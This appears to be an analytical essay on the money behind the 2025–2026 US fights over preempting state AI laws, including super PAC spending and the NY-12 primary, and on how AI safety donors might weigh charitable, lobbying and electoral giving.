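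Much of the organising came from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a nonprofit whose president, Brad Carson, later co-founded Public First Action. By ARI's own account (MacKenzie, *Senate Votes Down AI Law Moratorium in Reconciliation Bill*), it helped assemble coalitions of more than 130 advocacy groups and of 260 state legislators, and helped collect over 25,000 petitions from voters. ARI also reports that it held a press conference the Thursday before the vote for Republican state lawmakers who opposed the clause.

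On June 30, news reports said that Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican critic of the clause, had agreed with Cruz on a five-year version that exempted some state laws. But by that evening she was a lead sponsor of an amendment to delete the clause. The Senate adopted the amendment at about 4:30 the next morning by 99 votes to 1, according to EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025).

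ARI could do all this in seven weeks because it already had staff, contacts and a budget. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* cites a later Forbes report that ARI's funding came from "safety-focused" donor networks. Asking legislators to reject the clause was lobbying, so charities and 501(c)(4) groups could both pay for it. Neither of the large AI election networks existed yet, and with the midterms 16 months away, a super PAC would have had little to do.

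The lobbying's effect is harder to judge. Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America told CalMatters (2025) that pressure from groups as different as the Teamsters and the National Association of Evangelicals was key, but he works for an advocacy group and has some reason to credit advocacy. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors also opposed the clause, and they had their own reasons to defend state power.

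The vote was lopsided, but only a day earlier the clause's best-known Republican critic had accepted a compromise that might well have passed. The decisive change took less than 24 hours, too little time for a donor to fund anything new, so only people already working on the bill could have influenced the change.

### The defence bill: two weeks

By November 19, Republicans were again trying to preempt state AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). This time they wanted to use the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. President Trump publicly backed the idea, calling for "one Federal Standard". The Washington Stand reported in *AI Regulation Moratorium Fails to Pass Senate NDAA* (2025) that Republican opponents had got the provision removed by December 4. The final text had no preemption of state AI laws (*AI Policy Newsletter*,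 December 17, 2025).

The AI industry was better prepared than it had been in the spring. In the twenty weeks since the Senate vote, AI investors and executives had set up a super PAC, Leading the Future. On October 29 it announced a nonprofit offshoot, Build American AI, to run issue advertisements, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025). On November 24, five days after Quinlan's report, Leading the Future launched a $10 million campaign for a national law that would override state laws (Newsio's *AI super PAC launches $10 million campaign pushing ‘uniform’ national policy*, 2025).

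The industry's money therefore arrived in time, but the provision failed. Build American AI had probably spent only part of the $10 million when Republicans dropped the provision, and its campaign had aims beyond this bill. Still, the group had cash, staff and a message ready, and it could not get the provision passed in a Congress that its allies controlled.

The other side mostly used the coalition it had built in the summer. According to *AI Law Preemption Dropped from NDAA*, by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), more than 290 state lawmakers signed a letter to Congress, 30 more than ARI had organised before, and faith leaders, unions and whistleblowers sent their own letters. Letters cost little, but finding several hundred legislators who will sign at short notice is expensive, and ARI had done most of that work by July.

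Forbes called the wider contest a $150 million lobbying war. Much of the money was presumably in Leading the Future's election fund, which was of little direct use in a two-week fight over a defence bill.

Trump then acted without Congress. On December 11 he signed an executive order that required the attorney general to create a task force that would challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. *White House Issues Executive Order to Promote National AI Policy Framework* (2025), a note from the law firm Wiley, lists further instructions to the federal agencies that regulate communications and trade.

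An executive order needs no vote, so lobbying Congress could do little to stop it. Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, criticised the order the day after it was issued and published an article against it on December 15, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Even this quick response came after the order was in force. People who could reach White House staff in the week after preemption was dropped from the defence bill had the best chance of changing the text.

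The order did not end state regulation. Butler argued that a president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws, and six months later states were increasingly passing AI laws, as ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported. Colorado, however, replaced its AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. The lawsuits may have prompted the change, but Colorado had already been reconsidering the law.

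### The 2026 bills: most of a year

The third fight has moved much more slowly. On March 20, 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft that would have preempted state laws for three years. An AI safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

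Seven weeks later, on July 23, they introduced a narrower bill based on the draft, the FRONTIER Act (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). It would make the largest AI developers publish information about their models, submit to independent audits and report serious incidents, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). States could not impose new duties on developers in those three areas. They could still protect minors, make rules for companies that use AI and decide what their own agencies buy.

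By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). At the end of November, Congress still had not passed a preemption law.

A donor who followed this fight had time to use nearly any vehicle. Even someone who started from nothing on March 20 could have formed a 501(c)(4) group and had lobbyists at work before the June draft. The best time to suggest changes to the text was probably the seven weeks between the draft and the bill, because the sponsors were still rewriting it.

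The Federal Trade Commission gave the public even less time to respond when it asked on July 1 for comments on a proposed statement that federal law overrides some state AI laws, including Colorado's. EPIC sent its objections on July 31. A charity with a staff lawyer could file similar objections without using any of its lobbying limit.

Both sides had money before the June draft appeared. Public First Action had more than $50 million, including Anthropic's restricted gift, which could pay for lobbying. On the other side, former White House official Taylor Budowich started a $100 million campaign for Trump's AI agenda, according to MediaPost's *Group Initiates $100M Ad Campaign Promoting Trump's AI Agenda*. Another conservative nonprofit, Building America's Future, spent six figures on ads supporting a single federal standard, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *Pro-Trump Group Wades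 Into GOP Battle Over AI Regulation*.

On November 19, sixteen days after the midterms, Trahan proposed a version much closer than the June draft to what safety groups want. Its federal rules would override weaker state laws but leave stricter ones in place. The proposal leaves open who decides whether a state law is stricter.

### Leading the Future and Public First

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. Carson created Public First months later, explicitly to counter Leading the Future, according to Newsday. Despite the late start, Public First had enough cash for the primaries. The figures below come from three Axios reports: *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, which covers the first quarter of 2026; *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*, which covers the second quarter; and a report on Public First Action's fundraising.

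| Date | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | About $100 million at launch | Not yet formed |
| First-quarter reports, April 2026 | About $51 million in the main super PAC | More than $50 million in the 501(c)(4) group; about $2.8 million in its three super PACs |
| End of June 2026 | $31.5 million in the main super PAC | More than $80 million raised so far; about $2.1 million in the three super PACs |

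Some of these numbers are more reliable than others. Super PACs report their cash to the FEC, but the $50 million and $80 million figures come from Public First Action's own leaders. Leading the Future's announced totals are also less certain. In April it said its network had raised more than $140 million, while a late-June tally of federal filings came to just over $75 million, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). Pledges and money in groups that don't report to the FEC may explain the gap.

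The two networks moved their reserves about equally fast, though they kept them in different places. In the second quarter, Leading the Future sent $10 million each to Think Big, its arm for Democrats, and American Mission, its arm for Republicans. Public First Action sent nearly $10 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC, its super PAC for Democrats. That PAC also received $3.3 million from a sister super PAC. It began the quarter with about $1 million and ended it with $1.3 million, so it spent about $13 million in three months.

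A network's leaders can therefore keep money in a 501(c)(4) group without slowing down election spending, though the primary-activity rule still limits the total.

Public First Action also raised $20 million in the last ten days of June. Its organisers credited a backlash against the industry's attacks on candidates who favour regulation. Donors with available cash can evidently give quickly when they are angry. But the ten days began only about three days before the primary in which the group had invested most, so very little of the $20 million can have been used to reach voters there.

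### The New York 12th District primary

Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that by late October the two networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million on Alex Bores. Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, was running for an open House seat in Manhattan. He said AI donors had begun by pledging $10 million to stop him. His main opponents were Micah Lasher, the chosen successor of retiring congressman Jerry Nadler; Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy; and the lawyer George Conway.

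Leading the Future started first, spending $1.1 million against Bores before Public First's Democratic arm spent $450,000 supporting him on February 19. Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race* gives totals for early March, and Rogelberg's *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (2026) gives totals after the vote.

| Date in 2026 | For Bores | Against Bores |
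|---|---|---|
| February 19 | $450,000 | $1.1 million |
| Early March | $602,208 | $1.95 million |
| After the June 23 primary | $19 million | $8 million |

Bores's supporters spent much later than Leading the Future, though the early figures may leave out some small super PACs. By early March, Leading the Future had spent about a quarter of its eventual total, while Bores's supporters had spent about 3% of theirs. They spent the other 97% in the last fifteen weeks. Newsday's pre-election report put Public First's share at more than $6 million, less than half of its eventual total, so much of the money probably came in the final weeks.

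Published totals for the race differ because they count different groups. Rogelberg's $19 million covers all the pro-safety super PACs, including smaller ones such as DREAM NYC. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, counts about $15 million from Public First alone and more than $8.1 million from Leading the Future. Subtracting that $8.1 million from Sledge's figure for the two networks leaves about $13 million for Public First. The group therefore spent between about $13 million and $15 million, and the other pro-safety groups spent roughly $4 million to $6 million.

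The Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* gives a lower total of roughly $20 million for AI interest groups. West Side Spirit's *Micah Lasher Clinches NY-12 Democratic Nomination in Crowded Race* reports that super PACs spent $27 million in total. That looks too low, because AI groups alone account for $27 million. A super PAC backed by former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent another $10 million on Lasher, according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*.

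Lasher beat Bores by 39.1% to 35.0%, according to the Associated Press count in AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores*. Bores would have won if about one in nineteen of Lasher's voters had switched to him.

Both sides' money arrived in time, but its effect is much less certain. NOTUS counts the result as one of Leading the Future's first victories in a competitive race, and the margin was small enough that $8 million of attacks could have made the difference. However, more than twice as much AI money supported Bores as opposed him, and he had nearly twice as much super PAC support as Lasher received from the Bloomberg-backed group.

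The polls don't show whether the spending changed the result. In March, Public First Action's poll had Bores at 20% and Lasher at 19%, while Leading the Future's had Bores at 11% and Lasher at 6%. Each group had an interest in its own numbers. Prediction markets, where people bet on the outcome, already had Lasher well ahead before either side had spent most of its money. The simplest reading is that the favourite won, though advertising may have helped Bores finish so far ahead of Schlossberg, who came third.

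Lasher, who defeated Bores, also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future did not keep a supporter of regulation out of the seat. In his victory speech, Lasher promised not to take his cues from either AI company. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) concluded that the result would not necessarily scare other candidates away from the issue.

Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that both networks also wanted to send a signal to other politicians. Leading the Future wanted to show that legislators who write AI rules without the industry will face opposition, and Public First wanted to show that they will get help. Sending that signal might justify spending on a race a network expects to lose, though neither network has produced evidence that it changed any legislator's position. Bores told Sledge that the spending "really served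 to elevate the issue of AI", which could be true even though he lost.

### The November elections

AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 cycle, according to figures from the tracker Tech Influence Watch, reported by Stan. About a third went to the New York race, and the other 67 seats averaged about $770,000 each.

By mid-August, the tracker had counted $107 million raised and $55.5 million spent on federal races, according to *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (2026). The groups had around $50 million available eleven weeks before the general election and spent less than half that amount by the end. They had enough time and money to spend more, but mostly chose not to compete.

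Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes Sledge's analysis, reports that Leading the Future had spent only $7.4 million on general election races by October 26, while its network still had $34 million. It ended up spending about $10 million on those races, mostly in safe seats, where money almost never changes who wins but may earn the winner's gratitude. It had just over $20 million left after the election.

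Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Campaign finance observers told him that the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become, especially because of data centres and the threat to jobs. The groups' largest expenditure on a competitive general election race supports that explanation. Two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline".

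Most Republicans whom either network backed in the closest races also lost, but Democrats did well generally that year, so these defeats are poor evidence of the advertisements' effect. The victories are just as hard to interpret because, as Kovacevich points out, AI super PACs usually support incumbents, who nearly always win. AI was also a low priority for voters, ranking 29th of 39 issues in a Blue Rose Research survey of more than 6,000 people.

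OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", and it may be right about preemption. Democrats will control both chambers from January, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026), and Trahan's more protective proposal will have better prospects. But neither network can take much credit for the change in control, because both spent so little on the races that decided it.

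According to the same article, technology stocks lost $2.5 trillion in the days after the vote. A political budget kept in AI shares could shrink in a similar drop.

### Which money can arrive in time

The table compares each route with three windows: two weeks, as in the defence bill fight; two months, slightly longer than the budget bill fight; and a two-year election cycle. A "yes" means only that the money can arrive and be spent in time. The $10 million campaign in November 2025 and the $19 million effort for Bores both met that test but lost.

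| Route | Delay | Two weeks | Two months | Two-year cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charity with unrestricted cash | None | Yes, for lobbying within its limit | Yes, for lobbying within its limit | Yes, but never for elections |
| New grant from a foundation or DAF | No fixed legal wait; depends on the foundation or sponsor | Only if it approves quickly | Usually | Yes, but never for elections |
| Existing 501(c)(4) group with cash | None | Yes | Yes | Yes, with elections as a minority of its work |
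| New 501(c)(4) group | Days to form, longer to hire lobbyists | Unlikely | Yes | Yes, with the same restriction |
| Gift to a candidate | Same day | Yes, up to $3,500 per election | Yes, up to $3,500 per election | Yes, up to $7,000 for the primary and general election |
| Gift to party committees | A few days | Yes, but the party chooses the races | Yes, but the party chooses the races | Yes, but the party chooses the races |
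| New PAC giving at the $5,000 limit | Six months | No | No | Yes |
| Existing super PAC | Days | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| New super PAC | About two weeks with experienced staff | Barely | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic shares under lock-up | Up to six months after listing for most holders, a year for founders | Only shares already released | Only shares already released | Yes |
| Plan that needs an FEC opinion | Up to 60 days, if the agency has a quorum | No | Barely | Yes |

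## Whether donors should keep flexible money ready in advance

Apart from a charity with cash in the bank, every route that can deliver money within two weeks depends on someone who already holds flexible money. Some advisers to safety donors therefore recommend preparing before a political window opens. Their argument runs as follows:

1. When a window opens suddenly, some of the best uses of money are lobbying and electoral spending.
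2. Charitable money can pay for only a little of the lobbying and none of the electoral spending.
3. Other wealth takes too long to turn into cash.
4. So donors should hold flexible money, or give to political groups, before the window opens.

The point about charitable money applies fully to elections but only partly to bills. Charities can lobby within their limits. Philanthropy Daily notes that foundations and DAFs can also fund a 501(c)(4) group's work if that work fits their own mission. These grants leave more of the group's other money for politics.

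The argument that shares are slow to convert into cash is getting weaker. By mid-May 2027 at the latest, most Anthropic staff will be able to sell their shares within days, except when insider-trading rules stop them. After that, a donor will lose flexibility mainly by putting shares into a donor-advised fund (DAF).

The claim that political spending is among the best opportunities has the least evidence behind it. In late June, after AI super PACs had spent more than $50 million across 35 elections, Fortune judged that AI companies were "getting very little in return". Lobbying has a better record, because the Senate removed the ban on state AI laws in 2025. But the people who may have helped were already in place, and a donor with idle cash could not have hired them that week. So it matters a good deal whether a donor prepares by saving money or by paying for staff.

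### Quirk's multipliers

In *Dollars in political giving are less fungible than you might think* (2025), Quirk, posting as lincolnq, tried to calculate how much more a flexible dollar is worth to a political donor. He started with a deductible gift to a charity and changed one thing at a time.

| Change | Factor | Running total | Basis for the factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give up the tax deduction | 0.75 | 0.75 | An assumed tax rate of 25% |
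| Give to a 501(c)(4) group, which can lobby | 1.5 | 1.125 | Quirk's guess at how much organisations prefer such money |
| Give to a PAC, which can campaign | 2 | 2.25 | An advocacy group's case for PAC money |
| Give to a candidate, who gets cheaper airtime | 2 | 4.5 | An estimate that PACs pay two to three times as much at peak times |
| Give early | 3 | 13.5 | Mainly one person's preference for $3,000 in October 2025 over $10,000 the next summer |

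By these figures, a donor who would have given $1,000 to a charity can do 13.5 times as much for a political goal by giving early to a candidate instead. Quirk calls the numbers rough and says the factors multiply "with only a little bit of fudging".

None of the factors comes from a measured effect on a vote or a bill. The PAC factor comes from Movement Voter Project, an advocacy group that was asking for PAC donations. It reasoned that PAC money lets organisers name the politicians they want to defeat, which helps much less with a bill that has supporters in both parties. For early giving, Quirk also cites David Slifka's view that political gifts lose half their value after Memorial Day, at the end of May, which implies a factor of 2.

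Some practitioners agree with him. Ari Nessel, who founded two 501(c)(4) lobbying groups and a PAC, replied that money affects primaries without an incumbent far more than general elections, and that modest early support can affect who gets on the ballot. Nessel has relevant experience but also a professional interest in this kind of giving.

A bigger problem is that a single dollar can't get the full benefit of both factors. The airtime discount matters in the last weeks of a race, when stations charge super PACs the most. Early money is valuable because a campaign can hire staff before it has much else to spend. The discount is irrelevant to an early gift that the campaign spends on an organiser in January, and a gift saved for June advertisements loses much of the benefit of being early.

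The lobbying and campaigning factors have a similar flaw. A donor who wants to change a bill benefits from a 501(c)(4) group's freedom to lobby but has no use for cheap campaign airtime. If the donor instead wants a candidate to win a primary, a charity provides almost nothing toward that goal, so any multiple of the charity's value is close to meaningless.

More cautious values reduce the total sharply. The table below uses a 40% tax rate, the top of Quirk's range, and a factor of 1.2 for a 501(c)(4) group, the low end of his guess. It halves the claimed gain from PAC money to 1.5. The candidate factor is also 1.5, which fits a campaign that spends half its budget on broadcast time at half the super PAC price. Early giving gets a factor of 2, following Slifka.

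| Gift | Calculation | Value compared with a charity gift |
|---|---|---|
| Early gift to a candidate, Quirk's values | 0.75 × 1.5 × 2 × 2 × 3 | 13.5 |
| Early gift to a candidate, cautious values | 0.6 × 1.2 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 2 | 3.2 |
| The same, without the overlapping airtime factor | 0.6 × 1.2 × 1.5 × 2 | 2.2 |
| Late gift to a super PAC | 0.6 × 1.2 × 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Gift to a 501(c)(4) group, with no bonus for giving early | 0.6 × 1.2 | 0.7 |

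Flexible money still does better for early gifts to candidates, but only by a factor of two or three. It has almost no advantage for a late super PAC gift, and in the last row the lost deduction outweighs the freedom to lobby. These values are guesses too. A donor who thinks a few weeks of lobbying will decide whether a particular bill passes should use a much higher number for that bill.

Contribution limits also mean that the largest multiplier, the one for early gifts to candidates, applies only to small sums. A donor can give a candidate only $3,500 per election, so giving away $1 million at that rate would take 286 primaries, and very few primaries have a candidate who champions AI safety. For a reserve of that size, the relevant rows are those for super PACs and 501(c)(4)s.

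Some donors think Quirk understates the advantage of direct gifts. *Considerations around career costs of political donations*, an essay written for people who work on AI safety, says money given to a campaign is more than five times as effective as outside spending, and describes this as widely agreed. If so, direct gifts are even more valuable, but a large reserve is worth less because it can't go to candidates. A reader of Transformer calculated that AI company staff would need their direct gifts to be roughly 20 times as efficient to match the super PACs' influence, and asked whether any race had shown such a ratio. At five times the efficiency, the $880,000 that Anthropic employees had given by March would be worth $4.4 million of super PAC money, compared with the $25 million that super PACs had spent.

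### The deduction and the company match

For many Anthropic employees, giving up a charitable gift to make a political one costs more than Quirk's tax factor accounts for. A California employee might have held $1 million of shares for over a year that cost her almost nothing. If she sells them and gives the after-tax proceeds to a super PAC, it receives about $629,000.

If she puts the shares into her DAF instead, charities get the full $1 million plus any match from the company, and she gets a deduction. The deduction is worth 35 cents per dollar to people in the top bracket, according to a reader who worked on the 2025 tax law and replied to *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (Kaufman, 2025). If she has enough highly taxed income to use the whole deduction, she saves $350,000 in federal tax, which she can give to the super PAC. Choosing the super PAC over the DAF therefore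 adds only $279,000 to her political giving.

To fund lobbying, she could give the shares directly to a 501(c)(4) group, which would receive the whole $1 million. That is $650,000 more than she could give the group from her tax saving.

| Company match | Charitable money she gives up | How much more good a super PAC dollar must do | How much more good a 501(c)(4) dollar must do |
|---|---|---|---|
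| None | $1 million | 3.6 times | 1.5 times |
| 1:1 | $2 million | 7.2 times | 3.1 times |
| 3:1 | $4 million | 14.3 times | 6.2 times |

Without the tax step, a dollar to a super PAC is worth three charitable dollars by Quirk's own factors, and a dollar to a 501(c)(4) group is worth 1.5. The super PAC falls short of its threshold even without a match, and the 501(c)(4) group roughly breaks even. Applying his factor of 3 for early money raises the two values to 9 and 4.5, which favours political giving at a 1:1 match but not at 3:1. Even this comparison is generous to political giving, because charities can use early money too.

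An employee with an unused 3:1 match should therefore normally take it. The match covers only part of each employee's equity, so taking it in full still leaves a large holding outside the DAF. Those unmatched shares are the cheapest source of flexible money. Many employees have already made a binding pledge, so they no longer have a choice about the matched part.

### The case for selling AI shares early

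Before the listing, some safety donors argued that colleagues with shares in AI companies should sell most of the shares they meant to give away, donate the proceeds soon, and avoid putting the money in donor-advised funds unless they were sure they wanted to fund only charities. They expected a lot of money to reach the field within a year or two, after which each additional dollar would matter less.

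Kaufman, who gives away half his income, illustrated the point with a charity that expects $1 million from other donors this year and $10 million next year. An extra $100,000 would make up 9% of its budget this year but only 1% next year. He had seen in his own work that programmes take time to grow, so he expected groups to run short of capacity before they ran short of money. In *Preparing for a Flush Future*, Anschell (2026) also thought a large increase in funding was likely.

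The argument for spending early is stronger in politics. Lawmakers' staff come to trust a lobbyist over years, so paying one's salary early can still help when a bill appears. If AI becomes an issue that decides how people vote, politicians may follow public opinion more closely, and donors may have less influence.

Selling Anthropic stock early turned out to be expensive. In January 2026, Fortune reported talks that valued the company at $350 billion, and it listed in November at about $1.5 trillion. Ignoring dilution from new shares, $1 million of stock sold at the January valuation would have been worth about $4.3 million ten months later. The sale was justified only if a dollar spent early did more than four times as much good as one spent later, which is above even Quirk's factor of 3.

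Kaufman's example would meet that threshold, because his charity's other income grows tenfold and its early dollars are worth about nine times as much as later ones. If its income only tripled, early dollars would be worth less than three times as much, and the donor would have done better to hold the shares. The answer therefore depends on whether a group's funding is about to grow faster than the stock.

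Nobody could have relied on that rise. One reader told Kaufman in December 2025 that Anthropic had a 50% chance of never listing its shares, though it listed within a year. Even a donor who expects further gains has reason to sell enough to cover the next year's political gifts.

Waiting also lets donors learn. Suppose a donor thinks that $1 given to a lobbying group today does as much good as $2 given to the same group next year. If she might find a better group during that year, she might need only $1.50 next year to do as much good, so she should wait if she expects her shares to rise by more than half. People who put money into a donor-advised fund before they took an interest in politics can't take it back to spend on campaigns. But donors learn much of what they know by funding something and watching the result, so a donor who only waits may know little more a year later.

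Another risk of keeping the money personally is that the donor may never give it. In the replies to Kaufman, Nick Laing observed that surprisingly few people under 40 have given away millions after a windfall, and that most find reasons to keep what they had meant to donate. A DAF guards against this because the gift is irrevocable.

The advice to avoid DAFs also assumes that the best opportunities lie outside charities, which won't always be true. When a federal agency or the White House makes the decision, as with the December 2025 executive order, donors can use money in a DAF to fund a charity that presses officials directly.

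### Moving gifts from research to advocacy

Another reason for individual donors to favour political groups is that the field's large institutions can't easily fund them. Foundations and donor-advised funds can give freely to a research charity but not to a lobbying campaign. If an individual also gives to the research charity, she spends money that could have gone to the campaign on work that those institutions can fund.

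The comparison should use gifts that cost the donor the same amount. A $1 million cash gift to a charity costs a top-bracket donor about $650,000 after the federal deduction. She could instead make a nondeductible $650,000 cash gift to a 501(c)(4) group, so the switch makes sense if a dollar does at least 1.54 times as much good there as at the charity.

That condition has probably become easier to meet since Quirk wrote. Anthropic staff have pledged about $20 billion of stock to charity, not counting the company's match, while Public First Action had raised $80 million by the end of June. Eric Neyman noted in reply to Kaufman that much of the company's equity can go only to charities. Research that attracts those donors may soon have more money than researchers can use well.

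But a group's legal form is a poor guide to whether it needs money. Big donors avoid some charities that do advocacy. In the same discussion, David Manheim predicted that Anthropic's wealth would do little for people who want to pause AI development but might do a lot for interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally. A flexible donor who supports a pause may find that a charity promoting it needs her money more than a well-funded 501(c)(4) group does.

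Established advocacy groups also differ in how they divide their budgets. By Quirk's figures, the National Rifle Association spends about 80% through its 501(c)(4) organisation, the American Civil Liberties Union 40% and Planned Parenthood 15%. All three have both a 501(c)(3) and a 501(c)(4), so they can use whichever kind of money a donor has.

Lobbying is also harder to judge than research, because outsiders can check a research group's published papers, but a lobbyist's best work may be a private conversation that led to one clause being removed from a bill. A donor who moves $650,000 into lobbying needs an adviser who knows which groups congressional staff listen to.

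### Swapping charitable money for flexible money

A donor whose wealth is already in a DAF might still try to swap a $100,000 charitable grant for another donor's $100,000 gift to a super PAC.

Political families have long used a simpler version with hard money. The Los Angeles Times' *San Diego Rep. Scott Peters and the families of his congressional pals* (2016) described relatives of members of Congress giving similar amounts to one another's candidates. Paul Ryan, a campaign finance lawyer, called the practice "perfectly legal" in Campaign Legal Center's *Scott Peters and Congressional Pals Swap Donations*. He explained that parents who have given their own child the maximum can give to another candidate in exchange for a promise from that candidate's supporter to give to their child.

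The Los Angeles Times contrasted these swaps with the case of Babulal Bera, the father of a California congressman. Bera admitted to funnelling nearly $250,000 into his son's campaigns by reimbursing people who agreed to donate. Prosecutors counted more than 130 improper contributions from about 90 people. In a hard-money swap, each donor spends their own money without reimbursement.

A swap that involves a DAF lacks some of that protection. The FEC's *Contributions in the Name of Another are Strictly Prohibited* (2014) warns against reimbursing a contribution or "otherwise contributing in the name of another person". In the swap, the donor with cash gives $100,000 to the super PAC, and the DAF holder's grant then replaces a $100,000 charitable gift he had planned to make. He ends up with as much money as if she had repaid him. A lawyer could answer that the cash donor received nothing and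 freely chose both causes, but Ryan's remark about family contributions doesn't settle the matter.

Under section 4967 of the tax code, reproduced in the United States Code's *Donor Advised Funds* (2023), a DAF donor who benefits from a grant owes a tax of 125% of the benefit. The section doesn't specify whether a political favour counts as a benefit. If the IRS valued the favour at $100,000, the donor would owe $125,000, and a fund manager who knowingly approved the grant could owe $10,000.

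A swap also can't get around a legal ban on someone's political spending. If an engineer on a work visa arranges for a citizen to fund a super PAC in return for a charitable grant, the engineer is at least indirectly taking part in electoral spending. The same objection applies to a federal contractor.

Even a lawful swap requires unusual trust. One side has to give first, and the other can't sign a binding promise to follow without making the swap look more like a purchase. The DAF holder must also believe that her partner would otherwise have given to the charity. If he had already planned to fund the super PAC, she has directed $100,000 to his favourite charity without adding to the super PAC's funding.

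### Public records and government careers

Donors who might want a government job have a reason not to give their flexible money to candidates and PACs, because anyone can search those gifts by name, and reporters routinely do. Transformer reviewed the filings and reported that Jan Leike, a prominent alignment researcher at Anthropic, had given more than $24,000.

*Considerations around career costs of political donations* estimates that giving Democrats more than $10,000 makes it about 20% harder to get a civil service job under the Trump administration. Its author has a technical background and consulted about seven policy people. The effect seems small for technical posts and larger for leadership posts. Screening civil servants by their donations is illegal.

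Political appointments are more sensitive. The government has about 4,000 of them, few of which concern AI, and the White House checks candidates for loyalty. One person reportedly lost a fairly important post over a $25 gift to Hillary Clinton made years earlier. Giving to both parties doesn't make a donor look neutral. By one estimate, making up for gifts to Democrats would take a convincing story about a change of heart and about five times as much in gifts to Republicans.

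The essay advises only a minority of people not to donate. Those actively considering policy work in a Republican administration should generally hold back, except for some who would give at least $10,000 over two years and could give only to Republicans. For everyone else, the essay includes a long questionnaire meant to identify the 5% or so best suited to government. According to the essay, such jobs would probably never require more than about 40 technical people while the government was still picky about hiring.

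These figures are based on a few conversations and second-hand stories, and the essay's reviewers disagreed over whether its standards were too strict or too lax. The essay's main point doesn't depend on the exact numbers. If every technical expert avoided political gifts to protect their chances at a job that almost none of them would seek, candidates who supported AI safety would lose many of their most natural donors. The author also suspects that ties to the AI safety movement may currently hurt an applicant more than party affiliation does.

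A 501(c)(4) group offers donors more privacy, but it can't give to federal candidates, and giving to them is the best use of a small donation by both Quirk's estimate and this essay's. A donor with $3,500 who chooses privacy therefore gives up most of the donation's political value.

### Personal cash, a reserve or steady funding

A donor who wants to be ready for the next window can keep the money personally, give it to a 501(c)(4) group that holds it in reserve, or fund existing groups every year.

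| | Personal cash | Reserve in a 501(c)(4) group | Steady funding of existing groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| What $1 million of shares provides | $629,000 after tax | $1 million for lobbying | $1 million for lobbying, if the group is a 501(c)(4) |
| Candidates | Yes, within the limits | No | No |
| Super PACs | Yes, without limit | Yes, within the group's limit on electoral work | Only through a 501(c)(4) group, within the same limit |
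| Who decides in an emergency | The donor | The group's board | The group's managers |
| Can the donor take the money back? | Yes | No | No |
| Main weakness | The donor may be slow or change their mind | The money may sit idle | The group may have spent it before the window opens |

Of the three, only personal cash can go to candidates, but giving to them takes little money. Giving the maximum to ten congressional candidates requires $70,000 for the whole election cycle. A donor who expects to fund super PACs needs far more, and would do better to sell their shares in advance, since insider-trading rules could block a sale in the week the money is needed.

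A reserve in a 501(c)(4) group suits larger sums held in stock. Kaufman (2025), in *Don't Sell Stock to Donate*, estimates that a typical donor of $10,000 can add about $1,000 by giving stock instead of selling it first, and that this works for 501(c)(4) groups as well as charities. The gain is much larger at California's top tax rates. Unlike a DAF or a personal account, the reserve both prevents the donor from taking the money back and lets the group use it for lobbying and some electoral work.

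Much bigger donors have done this. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, Yvon Chouinard gave nearly $3 billion of stock in his clothing company, Patagonia, to a 501(c)(4) climate group, and the electronics magnate Barre Seid gave $1.6 billion in stock to a conservative 501(c)(4). Neither got a charitable deduction, but both avoided federal capital gains tax.

Public First Action has worked partly as a reserve. By July it had spent about $20 million of the $80 million it had raised, according to an article on the website of Rep. Lieu of California. Its co-founder Brad Carson said the donors included employees of OpenAI, Google, DeepMind and X. Holding money back let the group put millions into a race within weeks, but the donors had to trust its leaders to choose the races, and it lost the largest one.

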